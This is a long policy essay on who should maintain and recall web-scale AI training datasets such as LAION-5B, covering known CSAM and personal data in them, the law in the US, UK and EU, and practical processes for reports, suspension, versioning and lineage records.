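The curator is usually best placed to act on known CSAM, because it handles every file before anyone else downloads the dataset. One check at that point protects all later users. Developers who have already stored the images can check them too, as Amazon did with its training data.

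This ability depends on access to hash lists. After cleaning LAION-5B, LAION urged other groups to work with child-protection organisations to get these lists, and suggested a larger joint initiative to supply them to researchers. Thiel wanted at least one of these organisations to compute perceptual fingerprints of all the images it holds, which would help curators find altered copies. Until such help is widely available, it is unfair to judge a small team as if it had Amazon's tools. This excuse is weaker for LAION, which by Thiel's account had not consulted a child-safety organisation while building the dataset.

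No organisation keeps a list of private documents such as résumés and medical records, so both the dataset's curator or host and the people concerned have to help identify them. The curator or host should go first by running a detector over the whole dataset, because people can't reasonably search billions of entries and can't object to something they don't know about. The people concerned can then recognise their own documents immediately and say whether they object, which the curator or host has no way to tell.

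Assigning duties by ability carries one serious risk. If only those who scan their data have to act on what is in it, a company can avoid the duty by not scanning. Amazon's search led to hundreds of thousands of reports and months of public confusion, which the company would have avoided by not looking. The duty should therefore depend on what a party could find with reasonable effort, not on what it has found.

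### Does blaming open curators reward secrecy?

Outsiders could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Thiel expected some people to treat his report as evidence against open-source models, and told Hendrix that he suspected closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. Amazon's later discovery of known CSAM in its own data supports his suspicion. If curators who publish their datasets take all the blame, other developers will have good reason to say less about their own data.

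LAION makes the stronger claim that openness is the safest approach because anyone can inspect a dataset and help improve it. But LAION-5B was public for more than a year and a half before anyone confirmed that it linked to known CSAM, and NudeNet was available for six years. Most people could not lawfully search for such images, and nobody had the job of doing so. Publication also spread the links, and in NudeNet's case the images themselves, to people who would not have had them if the curators had kept the data private.

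Openness makes it possible to check a dataset but doesn't ensure that anyone does. The secrecy objection is therefore a good reason to examine closed datasets as well, but not to ask less of open ones. Thiel argued that closed datasets should be publicly auditable.

The objection is stronger against Gupta's proposal. Strict liability for *releasing* unvetted data could ruin a volunteer group that publishes a corpus, while a company that collected the same pages and kept them private would face no such liability. The company might train a model on the data and sell that model to millions of people, and nobody outside the company could search the data for the illegal images. A fairer rule would apply to anyone who collects web data on this scale, whether or not they publish it.

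### How far the infrastructure comparison goes

Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* (2024) says Common Crawl laid the "infrastructural foundation" for the generative AI boom. OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites, is an instructive precedent.

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The bug had been in released versions for two years. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, apart from consulting income. Within weeks, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies pledged several million dollars to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

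Shared web corpora resemble OpenSSL in that thousands of developers rely on the work of a few people, and each can easily assume that someone else has checked it. Repairs are also risky in both cases, because attackers can use a software patch to find weaknesses in unpatched systems, and people can use a careless dataset diff to find illegal images.

However, anyone could lawfully read OpenSSL's code and look for bugs, while very few people may lawfully search a corpus for CSAM. Installing the corrected version of OpenSSL also removed the bug from a server, even if its owner still had to replace stolen keys, whereas a developer who downloads a corrected corpus still has the model trained on the old one.

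"Safety-critical" is harder to justify, because engineers usually reserve the term for systems whose failure could kill or seriously injure people, such as aircraft controls. A finished model doesn't need its training corpus to run, so existing image generators kept working during the eight months LAION-5B was offline. Known CSAM in the dataset harmed the people shown but probably added little to what models could do.

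Poisoning is a better argument for the label, because one attack on a widely used corpus might plant the same backdoor in many models. The label could become appropriate if someone showed that such an attack could make models that control important systems behave dangerously, and not just produce gibberish. For now, these corpora are better described as shared infrastructure that can seriously harm people when nobody maintains it.

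It is doubtful that money would solve the problem, although the comparison with OpenSSL suggests it would. OpenSSL's developers already accepted that fixing bugs was their job, but they needed more people to do it. Common Crawl spent less than half of its revenue in 2023, and publishers say it has not met some removal requests made that year or earlier. Rewriting petabytes of old files might cost far more than the roughly $700,000 it had left over. But Common Crawl doesn't appear to have published an estimate, so a donor who wanted to pay for deletions wouldn't know how much to give.

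## What does the law ask of each party?

No law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to give anyone a general duty to maintain a web corpus or recall a faulty one. The existing duties come from laws on abuse images, personal data, copyright and AI transparency, and legislators wrote most of these laws for other situations.

### Dataset users: possessing illegal images

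US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if a picture shows a child under 12. The word "knowingly" protects a developer who downloaded the pictures listed in LAION-5B in 2022 without knowing that any were illegal.

That developer's position after December 2023 is less clear. Anyone who had read about Thiel's study knew that a full set of the pictures almost certainly included CSAM, but didn't know which files were illegal. US courts can treat people as knowing something if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A prosecutor could argue that a developer who kept the pictures and refused to check them did exactly that. The developer could reply that suspecting there are illegal files among billions is different from knowing that any particular file is illegal. No court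 appears to have decided this for a web corpus.

Federal law gives a narrow defence to people who find illegal images and act promptly. They must have had fewer than three images, let nobody except law enforcement see them, and either taken reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them and given law enforcement access. Anyone who had downloaded all of NudeNet, or all the pictures listed in LAION-5B, would be far over the limit. Prosecutors have little reason to charge a developer who reports such a discovery at once, but the developer would be relying on their discretion.

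British law is more generous. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 gives people a defence if they had a legitimate reason for possessing the picture, or if they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was. Either defence can apply to any number of images. However, a researcher can't get a ruling in advance that a reason is legitimate, and may have to prove it in court.

### Hosts: a duty to report but not to search

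In the United States, companies that store or transmit material for the public must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. Since 2024 they have also had to preserve what they report for a year. A first deliberate failure to report can bring a fine of up to $600,000, or $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users. But this law doesn't require them to search for CSAM, so a host can leave its datasets unscanned without violating it.

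How this duty applies to the host of a link index is untested. It is also unclear whether the duty covers files that a company collected for its own training, rather than files its customers stored. Amazon and others reported the files they had collected for training anyway.

*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) describes rules that the British regulator Ofcom finalised in November 2026. If Parliament approves them, from February 2027 large platforms will have to search publicly shared content for CSAM, including images that nobody has catalogued. It is uncertain whether a dataset host would count as a large platform. Even if it did, a tool that examines images would find none in an index of links.

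### Independent researchers: few lawful ways to check

Research is not a defence to possession under US federal law. A researcher who picks out the most suspicious entries and downloads the images can even be in a worse position than someone who downloads carelessly, because the researcher can hardly claim not to have known what the images might show.

Hash lists avoid this problem because possessing hashes is not the same as possessing CSAM, but the organisations that hold the lists control who gets them. US law lets NCMEC share hashes with online service providers, and only to help them stop the sexual exploitation of children. A university or volunteer group usually isn't such a provider, so it needs a special arrangement.

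Confirming a match is even harder, because someone has to look at the picture. In practice, that person works for the police or a recognised organisation such as NCMEC, C3P or the Internet Watch Foundation, which is why Thiel needed C3P's help.

### The PROACTIV bill

The US *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* would remove some of these obstacles. Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 22 July 2025. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) one year to publish a framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in scraped training datasets. NIST would consult NCMEC and the Justice Department, among others, and the National Science Foundation would support research into better methods.

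Nobody would have to follow the framework, but those who did would get legal protection. Courts would have to dismiss any claim against an AI developer or data collector for detecting, removing or reporting CSAM in line with the framework. The protection would not cover intentional misconduct, malice, recklessness or gross negligence.

The sponsors say in Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that they want to make sure companies acting in good faith "aren't legally punished for accidentally handling CSAM". The bill's wording may not achieve this, because "cause of action" normally refers to a civil claim and possessing CSAM is a crime. The existing protection for online services that report to NCMEC expressly covers both civil claims and criminal charges. Unless Congress adds similar words to the bill, a cautious lawyer could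 still advise a developer not to look for CSAM.

The U.S. Senate bill also leaves out some of the people most likely to find a problem. It defines a data collector as someone who specialises in collecting or preparing large amounts of data for AI training. LAION would probably count, but an outside researcher like Thiel, who studied other people's data, probably would not. A host would qualify only if it also developed AI systems or prepared data. Common Crawl's archive might fall outside the bill too, because the bill covers only data collected to train AI, and Common Crawl has served many other uses since 2008.

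The sponsors cite nearly half a million AI-related reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 as evidence that AI-generated abuse images are spreading. Most of these were Amazon's reports about its training data, so the figure is better evidence for the need to check datasets than for the spread of AI-generated images.

The bill had made no progress a year after its introduction. In July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 2381 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed it as referred to the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

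### Authorised testing in Britain

Britain has gone further, but for models, not datasets. In November 2025, Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI system could produce abuse images, or faced serious legal risk if they did (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). They therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed.

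The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Since 29 June, it has allowed ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers are protected only if ministers have made the regulations and the testers have been authorised. The government expects to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that testers may have to pay fees and follow conditions, and could be fined for breaking those conditions.

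The Act defines testing as examining whether a technology was made to create illegal material or could be used to create it. Checking a dataset instead means looking for illegal material that is already there. The defence can cover activities "in connection with" a test, so an authorised tester might be able to inspect a suspicious model's training data. But checking a web corpus on its own appears to fall outside the definition.

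### Curators: personal data in Europe

No court appears to have decided whether a curator who publishes a link index distributes the illegal images it links to. Data protection law is clearer about personal information, at least in Europe.

Under the GDPR, a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if anyone can see it online. A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. LAION, a German organisation, is a controller because it decided what to collect and for what purpose. A host that only stores a dataset for its curator is more likely to be a processor, which has fewer duties.

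Hong and colleagues conclude that a company that trains a model on CommonPool also becomes a controller, unless it acts on another controller's behalf. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It is less clear whether it covers CommonPool's curators if they have no base in the EU. Hong and colleagues suggest that crawling European websites could count as monitoring, and point out that European regulators applied the GDPR to Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of faces. But Clearview sold a service for identifying people, which is much closer to monitoring than collecting captioned images for research is.

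Suppose the runner in the finish-line photograph lives in Hamburg. She can ask LAION, or a company that has saved the picture, to erase it. The controller needs a lawful basis for keeping it, and getting consent for billions of pictures is unrealistic. Most controllers would rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing their interests against hers. Health information and other sensitive data need stronger grounds. The controller can refuse if erasure would seriously impair scientific research, but deleting one entry out of billions would rarely do so.

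A controller may still struggle to find a person's entry. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who knows only that a scraper may have taken a photograph from their blog. With a copy of the photograph, the controller could search by perceptual hash or CLIP vector. CommonPool's face blurring doesn't remove the duty to respond, because the tool missed many faces and a caption can name a person whose face is blurred.

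The GDPR also contains the nearest thing in current law to a recall duty. If a controller has made personal data public and has to erase it, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person concerned wants links and copies erased. Article 19 also requires the controller to notify each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

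These provisions fit a link index well, but they are weakest when the curator doesn't know who has downloaded the dataset, which is also when a recall would be hardest. LAION had no complete list of the people who had downloaded LAION-5B, so it could reasonably argue that it was impossible to notify each of them. A curator that kept a register of users would find that much harder to argue. The rule therefore gives curators a reason not to keep the records that a recall would need.

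### Personal data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses, so people's rights depend on which state they live in. California's law covers for-profit businesses above a certain size. Oregon's applies to organisations that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents, and since 2025 it has included non-profits. Hong and colleagues think neither law applied to CommonPool's academic curators when they compiled the dataset, but a large company that trains on it could easily be covered.

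Both states exempt "publicly available" information, which covers government records, widely distributed media, and information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. Information isn't exempt just because anyone can find it online. Hong and colleagues argue that a curator who automatically scrapes billions of items cannot have a reasonable belief about each person's intentions.

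This argument is strong for a passport or résumé that someone copied to an image-hosting site. It is weaker for a photograph from a newspaper's website, and Hong and colleagues accept that some news and social media content may be exempt. A company therefore can't claim the exemption for all of CommonPool, but it could probably claim it for many individual entries. It would have to check where each picture came from to know which ones.

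If a website changes after collection, it is harder to tell whether its pictures were public when they were collected. One site that supplied 0.4% of CommonPool's entries now shows visitors a login page. Hong and colleagues note that its pictures might not count as public if the login page already existed when the curators collected them. The site was probably open then, because the curators' program downloaded the pictures without logging in, but the published table doesn't record whether it was.

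Oregon's consent requirement covers a child's data only if the exemption for publicly available information doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues go too far when they write that a company can't avoid the requirement by taking a child's details from a public website. They reason that the state treats all children's data as sensitive, but sensitive data is a type of personal data, and they also explain that publicly available information doesn't count as personal data in Oregon. The exemption often won't apply, because someone other than the child usually posted the child's picture, but this has to be shown in each case.

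They also overstate what Californians can have deleted. California's right of deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the person making the request, but a scraper usually collects it from someone else's website. Oregon's right expressly includes data obtained from other sources. If the runner moved from Hamburg to Portland, she might still be able to have the photograph deleted, but her request would be much weaker if she moved to Los Angeles.

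Keeping such data also brings security duties. If hackers stole the credit card numbers and driving licences in a company's copy of CommonPool, state laws could require the company to notify the people affected, even if it had no way to contact them.

### The Hamburg copyright rulings

LAION has won twice in court, but both rulings concerned copyright. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued it for downloading one of his pictures from a stock photography site whose terms prohibited automated scraping. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case under Germany's copyright exception for scientific research. The court accepted that building a free dataset could count as research even if companies later used the dataset commercially.

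A higher court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that the general exception for text and data mining also protected LAION, because the site had not stated its objection in a form machines could read at the time. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

These rulings concern the copy LAION made while comparing the picture with its caption. They help curators who need to download pictures before filtering them, for example by checking them against a hash list. They do not decide whether a developer may train a model on the pictures, and they do not permit anyone to keep CSAM or ignore a request to erase personal data.

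### Model developers: liability for the model

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. Under the Act, UK ministers set the start date for England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own.

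The offence covers anything "made or adapted" for creating abuse images. In a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the government states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose. On that reading, a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that someone had trained on abuse images would be illegal, but the original model would not, even though its training data probably included some CSAM. A host is exempt if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the model once it finds out. A credible report to a host would therefore have legal consequences, while a withdrawal notice for a dataset currently has none.

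Data protection law can also apply to a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The GDPR can still apply if someone could realistically extract that data. The board also said that regulators can order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, in some cases, the model itself. This power is largely untested on models trained on billions of web pages.

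In the United States, a 2026 lawsuit against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, now also includes Stability AI. The case could help clarify what AI developers are liable for, but its allegations don't establish that a developer broke the law.

### Could disclosure laws trace a recalled dataset?

To act on a recall, regulators and the public would need to know which models used the dataset. Two recent laws require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary for each general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks). California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation on their websites.

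| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026 |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links if available | Sources or owners of the datasets, in a high-level summary |
| Dates | Latest date of data collection | When the data was collected and when the developer first used it |
| Exact version of each dataset | Not required | Not required |
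| List of files used | Not required | Not required |

The EU summary is more useful for finding possible users of a withdrawn dataset. The official template requires developers to name large public datasets, defined as those that make up more than 3% of the public data used for a type of content, such as images or text. A developer who trained mainly on LAION-2B would therefore have to name it. But the name would not distinguish the original edition from the cleaned one, and a developer who used a derived dataset could name only the derived one.

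California's law can sometimes fill this gap, because it requires developers to disclose when they first used the data. A developer who first used LAION-2B in 2023 must have used the original, since the cleaned edition did not exist yet. However, the law requires only a high-level summary, and some developers may try to satisfy it with a phrase such as "publicly available data", which would give readers a date but no dataset name.

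Older models are the most important ones to trace for LAION-5B and also the hardest. Their developers have until August 2027 to publish an EU summary, and some may not have to publish one at all. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat an image generator as a general-purpose model only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 150,000 hours on A100 processors, which can perform at most about 312 trillion calculations a second in this kind of work:

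150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

Processors rarely run at more than about half their top speed during training, so the real figure was probably below the threshold. One of the best-known models trained on LAION data may therefore not be covered by the EU's disclosure rule.

These laws could help a regulator decide which developers to question. But even complete summaries under both laws could not show whether a particular illegal image was in a model's training data, because neither law requires developers to keep or publish hashes of the files they downloaded.

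## What would working maintenance and recall require?

In a recall, unlike a withdrawal, someone notifies the people who hold copies, and they remove or repair them. No large web corpus appears to have gone through a complete recall. Most of the necessary tools already exist, but someone has to connect them and take responsibility for using them.

### Receiving reports

Maintenance and recall begin with a contact address and a person whose job is to answer. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, standard questionnaires in which curators state, among other things, who maintains a dataset and how to reach them. CommonPool has a datasheet, but a published contact doesn't guarantee a reply. People also need to find their own data before they can complain about it. LAION's curators recommended a search website for this, but Hong and colleagues found it was no longer accessible.

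Reporting systems for AI products are little help with datasets. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them, including those of OpenAI, Google and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Four accept reports only about their own company's systems, and only three allow anonymous reports. Only one, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on CSAM, although submitting the evidence can itself be a crime.

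Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many organisations, and it directs anyone reporting CSAM to the authorities instead. When it was released in July 2026, the form was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Its developers left the problem of flaws spreading through shared training data for future work.

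One complaint is often too little evidence to justify much action, so it helps to keep complaints together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting users' reports about an AI system over time and looking for patterns. Anyone who had seen together all the early warnings about LAION's data would have had good reason to ask a child-protection organisation for help.

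### Private notice, severity and suspension

Someone who finds a serious problem should tell the curator and the host before telling the public. Researchers who find software flaws usually set a deadline for publishing them, so that the company can't ignore the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally allows 90 days. A week would be more than enough for a dataset, because a curator can stop downloads the same day, as LAION did, while a software company has to write and test a patch. The researcher should report CSAM to a child-protection organisation at once, whatever the deadline.

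Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) set unusually clear deadlines for handling takedown requests for *The Moltbook Files*, a small dataset of 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from a social network for AI agents. They promise to acknowledge requests within 24 hours and act on them within 30 days. By comparison, LAION took seven months to answer the complaint of August 2022.

Thirty days is reasonable for an ordinary request, and the GDPR normally allows a month. It is too long for some of what Brach and colleagues found, including passwords and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets, which a thief could use within minutes. A curator could set deadlines by severity instead:

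| Finding | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM, once a child-protection organisation confirms it | Suspend all downloads | 24 hours |
| Passwords, identity documents, medical records or signs of poisoning | Block the entries or pause downloads | A few days |
| An ordinary request to erase personal data | Remove the entry | 30 days |
| Spam, duplicates or dead links | Remove them in the next planned version | None |

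Even one illegal image justifies suspending a dataset of billions of entries, because deleting only that image's entry would let people find it by comparing the two versions, and a suspension is easy to reverse. The curator should contact other hosts at the same time. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) found that someone had uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft withdrew it.

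### Checking the data and publishing a new version

Curators should compare a corpus with hash lists before they first release it, but they rarely do. Re-LAION-5B, which LAION described as the first web-scale set of image links to be thoroughly cleaned of links to suspected CSAM, came out two years after the original LAION-5B.

The comparison needs little computing. An MD5 hash is 16 bytes, so the 16.2 million hashes that LAION received take up about 260 megabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. At a million comparisons a second, checking 5.85 billion entries takes less than two hours. Getting permission to use the lists takes much longer, so curators should arrange it before they collect any data.

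The check should be repeated as the lists grow, perhaps once a year. The curator could release a yearly edition and hide any new matches among removals they want to make anyway, such as personal data and explicit pictures. For text, the curator can keep a search index and query it whenever a new problem comes up. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed a 363-gigabyte part of FineWeb in under nine hours.

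The curator then publishes the new version with its safe diff. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that hosts assign a new version number whenever a file changes. Luccioni and colleagues also want every dataset to have a digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that journals give their articles. The DOI stays the same when the information linked to it changes, so a reader who follows an old citation can find a withdrawal notice instead of a dead page. Luccioni and colleagues cite research in which only about 3% of computer vision datasets had a DOI.

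Croissant, a format for describing datasets in a file that programs can read, is much more common. According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), over 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone have such a file. In 2026, NeurIPS began requiring dataset submissions to its evaluations and datasets track to include information about responsible use in the Croissant file.

Many of these files are incomplete, because a platform can automatically describe how the data is arranged but not where it came from. The papers that introduce datasets often leave gaps too. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) searched 602 such papers for the information that belongs in 30 Croissant fields, and found that the average paper covered 19. More than 99% of the papers named the dataset's creator, but fewer than a quarter said when the data was collected. Without those dates, a user can't tell which version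 of a hash list the curator could have checked.

### Reaching people who have copies

A curator can contact only the users it knows about. People must identify themselves before downloading Re-LAION-5B, which is gated, whereas anyone can download FineWeb without giving a name. A gate produces an incomplete list of users, because people can enter false details or pass the data on, but LAION had no such list for the original dataset.

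Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard withdrawal report that covers the reasons, the plan, appeals, the timeline, later access and the use of the dataset in publications. Their example is FaceFeels, a hypothetical dataset of six million faces. Its creators kept the email addresses of everyone who downloaded it, and they write to all of them asking them to stop using the data. They also ask another repository to delete its copy within 30 days and post a notice. Users have 30 days to appeal, and the creators respond within 15 days.

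This is a good model for notices, but its timeline is wrong for urgent cases. The FaceFeels creators announce the withdrawal 30 days before they take the dataset down, which gives people time to save a copy. For CSAM, the suspension has to come before the announcement.

To reach users the curator doesn't know, Luccioni and colleagues propose a central public list of withdrawn datasets, run by a conference such as NeurIPS or a professional body. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar proposal for tests of AI models, which would let government agencies and industry groups add tests whose developers have disappeared. No such list appears to exist for web corpora, though some catalogues keep a version for their own datasets. LNDS's *Deprecate datasets*, a guide to Luxembourg's national data catalogue, explains how managers can mark a dataset as unsuitable for new work while keeping its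 record. A central list would need a more permanent host than Papers With Code, a research website that once marked MS-Celeb-1M as withdrawn but was closed by Meta in 2025.

Few people will consult a list before every training run, but software could do it for them. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind Croissant, added a way to state permissions and restrictions in version 1.1 of the format. Chernov (2026), in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*, points out that it doesn't specify how a program should check them or what the program should do if it can't. His extension records a dataset's current status and the conditions for using it, and a program that follows it refuses any request it can't verify. This added about 12 millionths of a second per decision.

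A download tool with this feature could refuse to load a withdrawn dataset. It would have to fetch the latest status each time, because the description saved with an old copy would still list the dataset as available. It wouldn't stop anyone who used a different tool.

### Tracing models and confirming removal

To find the affected models, developers need lineage records, which link each model to the data used to train it. A precedent is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. When a component turns out to be faulty, a company can search these lists for the products that contain it. In July 2026, the US government and its partners updated the recommended contents of an SBOM in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

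A version of the software bill of materials for AI came out in May 2026. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, welcomes the G7 countries' agreement on its minimum contents. SecurityWeek lists seven groups of information, including one about datasets. The document is guidance, so developers don't have to follow it.

A useful record would include the version's hash and the developer's own list of downloaded files, not just the dataset's name. The developer could then compare the file list with the safe diff and see which models had trained on removed entries. Since unlearning is unreliable, the developer would still have to decide whether to retrain those models, filter their output or leave them unchanged.

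Users should also confirm that they have removed the entries. The curator can calculate the hash that the old table should have once a user applies the diff, and compare it with the hash the user sends back. A match shows that the user has a correctly cleaned table, but not that they deleted the old one or the pictures. Nobody appears to run even this limited check for a web corpus. Hosts are easier to check, because anyone can try the download.

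The last step is controlled access for researchers who still need the old version. In the FaceFeels example, the creators keep a full copy and let approved researchers use it for audits but not to train face recognition. If a link index leads to CSAM, the curator should leave out the web addresses as well as the images.

### Replaying LAION-5B

LAION released its cleaned edition 255 days after the withdrawal. Its log and the dates of its files show where the time went.

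| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | 0 | LAION withdraws the dataset |
| 22 February 2024 | 65 | It records matches with the first large hash list |
| 24 April 2024 | 127 | It records matches with the last hashes, from Thiel |
| 3 July 2024 | 197 | It finishes the last files |
| 30 August 2024 | 255 | It announces the cleaned edition |

Half of the 255 days passed before LAION had all the hashes, although it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation when it withdrew the dataset. If LAION had arranged access to the lists in advance, and Stanford had included Thiel's hashes in a private notice, the matching could have taken days instead of 127. LAION doesn't explain the 58 days between the last files and the announcement, which may have been used for legal or outside checks. Without these two delays, the revision would have taken about 70 days (255 − 127 −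 58).

The delay mattered to people who already had copies of the dataset. It didn't expose new official users to the links, because nobody could get the dataset from LAION during those months. LAION urged people with copies to delete them or remove the links themselves, but didn't give them a safe diff until August. Every copy of the table included unsafe scores, so LAION could have asked users on the first day to delete everything its detector had flagged. This rough remedy would have removed about 3% of the entries, including most of the links to confirmed images, which had high unsafe scores.

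Acting on the early warnings would have helped more than repairing the dataset faster. If LAION had treated the August 2022 complaint as urgent and checked the dataset against hash lists within 30 days, it could have suspended downloads about 15 months earlier than it did. Even that would have been too late for the first version of Stable Diffusion, which came out the same month as the complaint.

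A check before release would have helped with that model too, but it would have missed a lot. The lists from the two child-protection organisations matched only about half of the links LAION eventually removed, and the lists were probably shorter in 2022. LAION would also have needed perceptual hashes and a classifier to look for the rest.

Some harms would have remained even if LAION had done everything right after the withdrawal. People it couldn't identify would have kept their copies, and developers would have kept the models they had already trained. The illegal images would also have stayed online until the websites removed them. A good recall would mainly have reduced the number of copies of those images.

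### What software and cars can teach

Some software security practices would be useful for datasets, such as private notice, deadlines and a public number for each known flaw. Developers could cite the number to record that they had dealt with a problem, without anyone naming the illegal entries.

The comparison fails when it comes to publishing details. Security researchers can eventually publish a full description of a flaw, which puts pressure on the company and helps others defend themselves. A researcher who finds links to CSAM can never publish them and can only announce that the problem exists, so the public has to rely on a child-protection organisation to confirm it.

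Car recalls show the value of knowing who has the product. In the United States, a manufacturer can find owners through registration records. It must notify them of a safety defect and repair it, usually at no charge. Each car has its own identification number, so the manufacturer can count how many have been repaired. Copies of a dataset have no such numbers, and any user can make more copies.

Developers also have less incentive to act on a recall notice than car owners do. The owner of a car with faulty brakes has an obvious reason to get them fixed, but a developer who deletes a stranger's photograph is doing work that benefits the stranger. A notice is therefore likely to achieve less for data than for cars unless hosts, conferences or regulators follow it up.

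### Money, reproducibility and secret lists

Small non-profits can't pay for all of this alone. A contact address and a yearly hash check cost little, but staff who can answer within a day are expensive. If each person cost $200,000 a year, a team of five would cost $1 million, about two-thirds of Common Crawl's 2024 revenue. One such team could serve several datasets, and the companies that use those datasets could easily afford it.

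Documentation also takes time. Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors had trouble submitting datasets to NeurIPS in 2025, mainly because of hosting limits and Croissant metadata files. Language models can draft these files, but the researchers found the models unreliable on the longer answers about responsible use. If a group can't keep up with this work, Luccioni and colleagues argue that it may be better to withdraw a dataset carefully than to maintain it badly.

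Removing entries from a link index makes experiments only a little harder to repeat, because links fail over time anyway. Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5% fewer entries than the original, and at the rate measured for CommonPool, that many links would fail in about six months. Removal is a bigger problem for text corpora, whose contents don't disappear by themselves. Version numbers still let researchers state exactly which text they used, and controlled access lets a few of them return to the old version.

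Secrecy is a harder problem. An offender with a hash list could check whether an organisation had catalogued a particular image, and alter the image until it no longer matched. But while the list is secret, outsiders would struggle to notice any mistakes in it, or any hashes that a government had added to suppress legal pictures.

Curators could, however, check their datasets without holding the lists, by sending their own hashes to a child-protection organisation that would run the comparison and return only the matches. The hashes for all of LAION-5B would take up about 94 gigabytes, which is easy to send. This arrangement would keep the list secret but wouldn't show whether it was accurate, so independent inspectors should audit a sample. Errors matter more when matches are reported to the police, because a false report could seriously harm the person who posted the picture, while wrongly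 removing a picture does little harm to a dataset of billions.

Strict duties might also discourage people from publishing datasets at all. That risk is real if curators are liable for every illegal image, including those that no available tool could have found, but it is much smaller if they only have to follow a reasonable process. A curator who checked the lists, answered reports on time and suspended the dataset when necessary would then not be liable for an illegal image that was missed. The duties should also depend on scale, since a student who publishes 5,000 photographs of birds doesn't need an emergency contact. Some volunteers would still decide against publishing a billion-image scrape, which is probably the right decision if nobody is willing to answer reports about it.

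### Who could be the steward?

| Candidate | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Curator | Knows how the dataset was made and can correct it | May have no money or staff after the project ends |
| Host | Controls downloads and can contact registered users | Can't inspect every dataset or reach copies elsewhere |
| Funded consortium | Can share experts and hash checks among many datasets | Depends on its members' money and can't compel others |
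| Public body | Has legal powers and can have stable funding | May act slowly, and its powers end at the border |

The host is the best default steward for a widely used corpus. It can suspend downloads within minutes, enforce version numbers and display a notice where people look for the data, and it usually outlasts the project team. Hugging Face can't examine a million datasets closely, but it could start with large web corpora and the most downloaded datasets. While curators are active, they should still decide what belongs in a dataset, because they understand its filters better than the host.

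A consortium would be better at work that every corpus needs, such as repeated hash checks, and could take over abandoned datasets, including CommonPool if its curators no longer respond. MLCommons already maintains Croissant for many companies and universities, so such cooperation is realistic. AI companies would have to provide most of the money. The consortium should publish its response times so outsiders can see whether its funders get special treatment. The training-data summaries the EU requires could help divide the cost, since they list the large public datasets each developer used.

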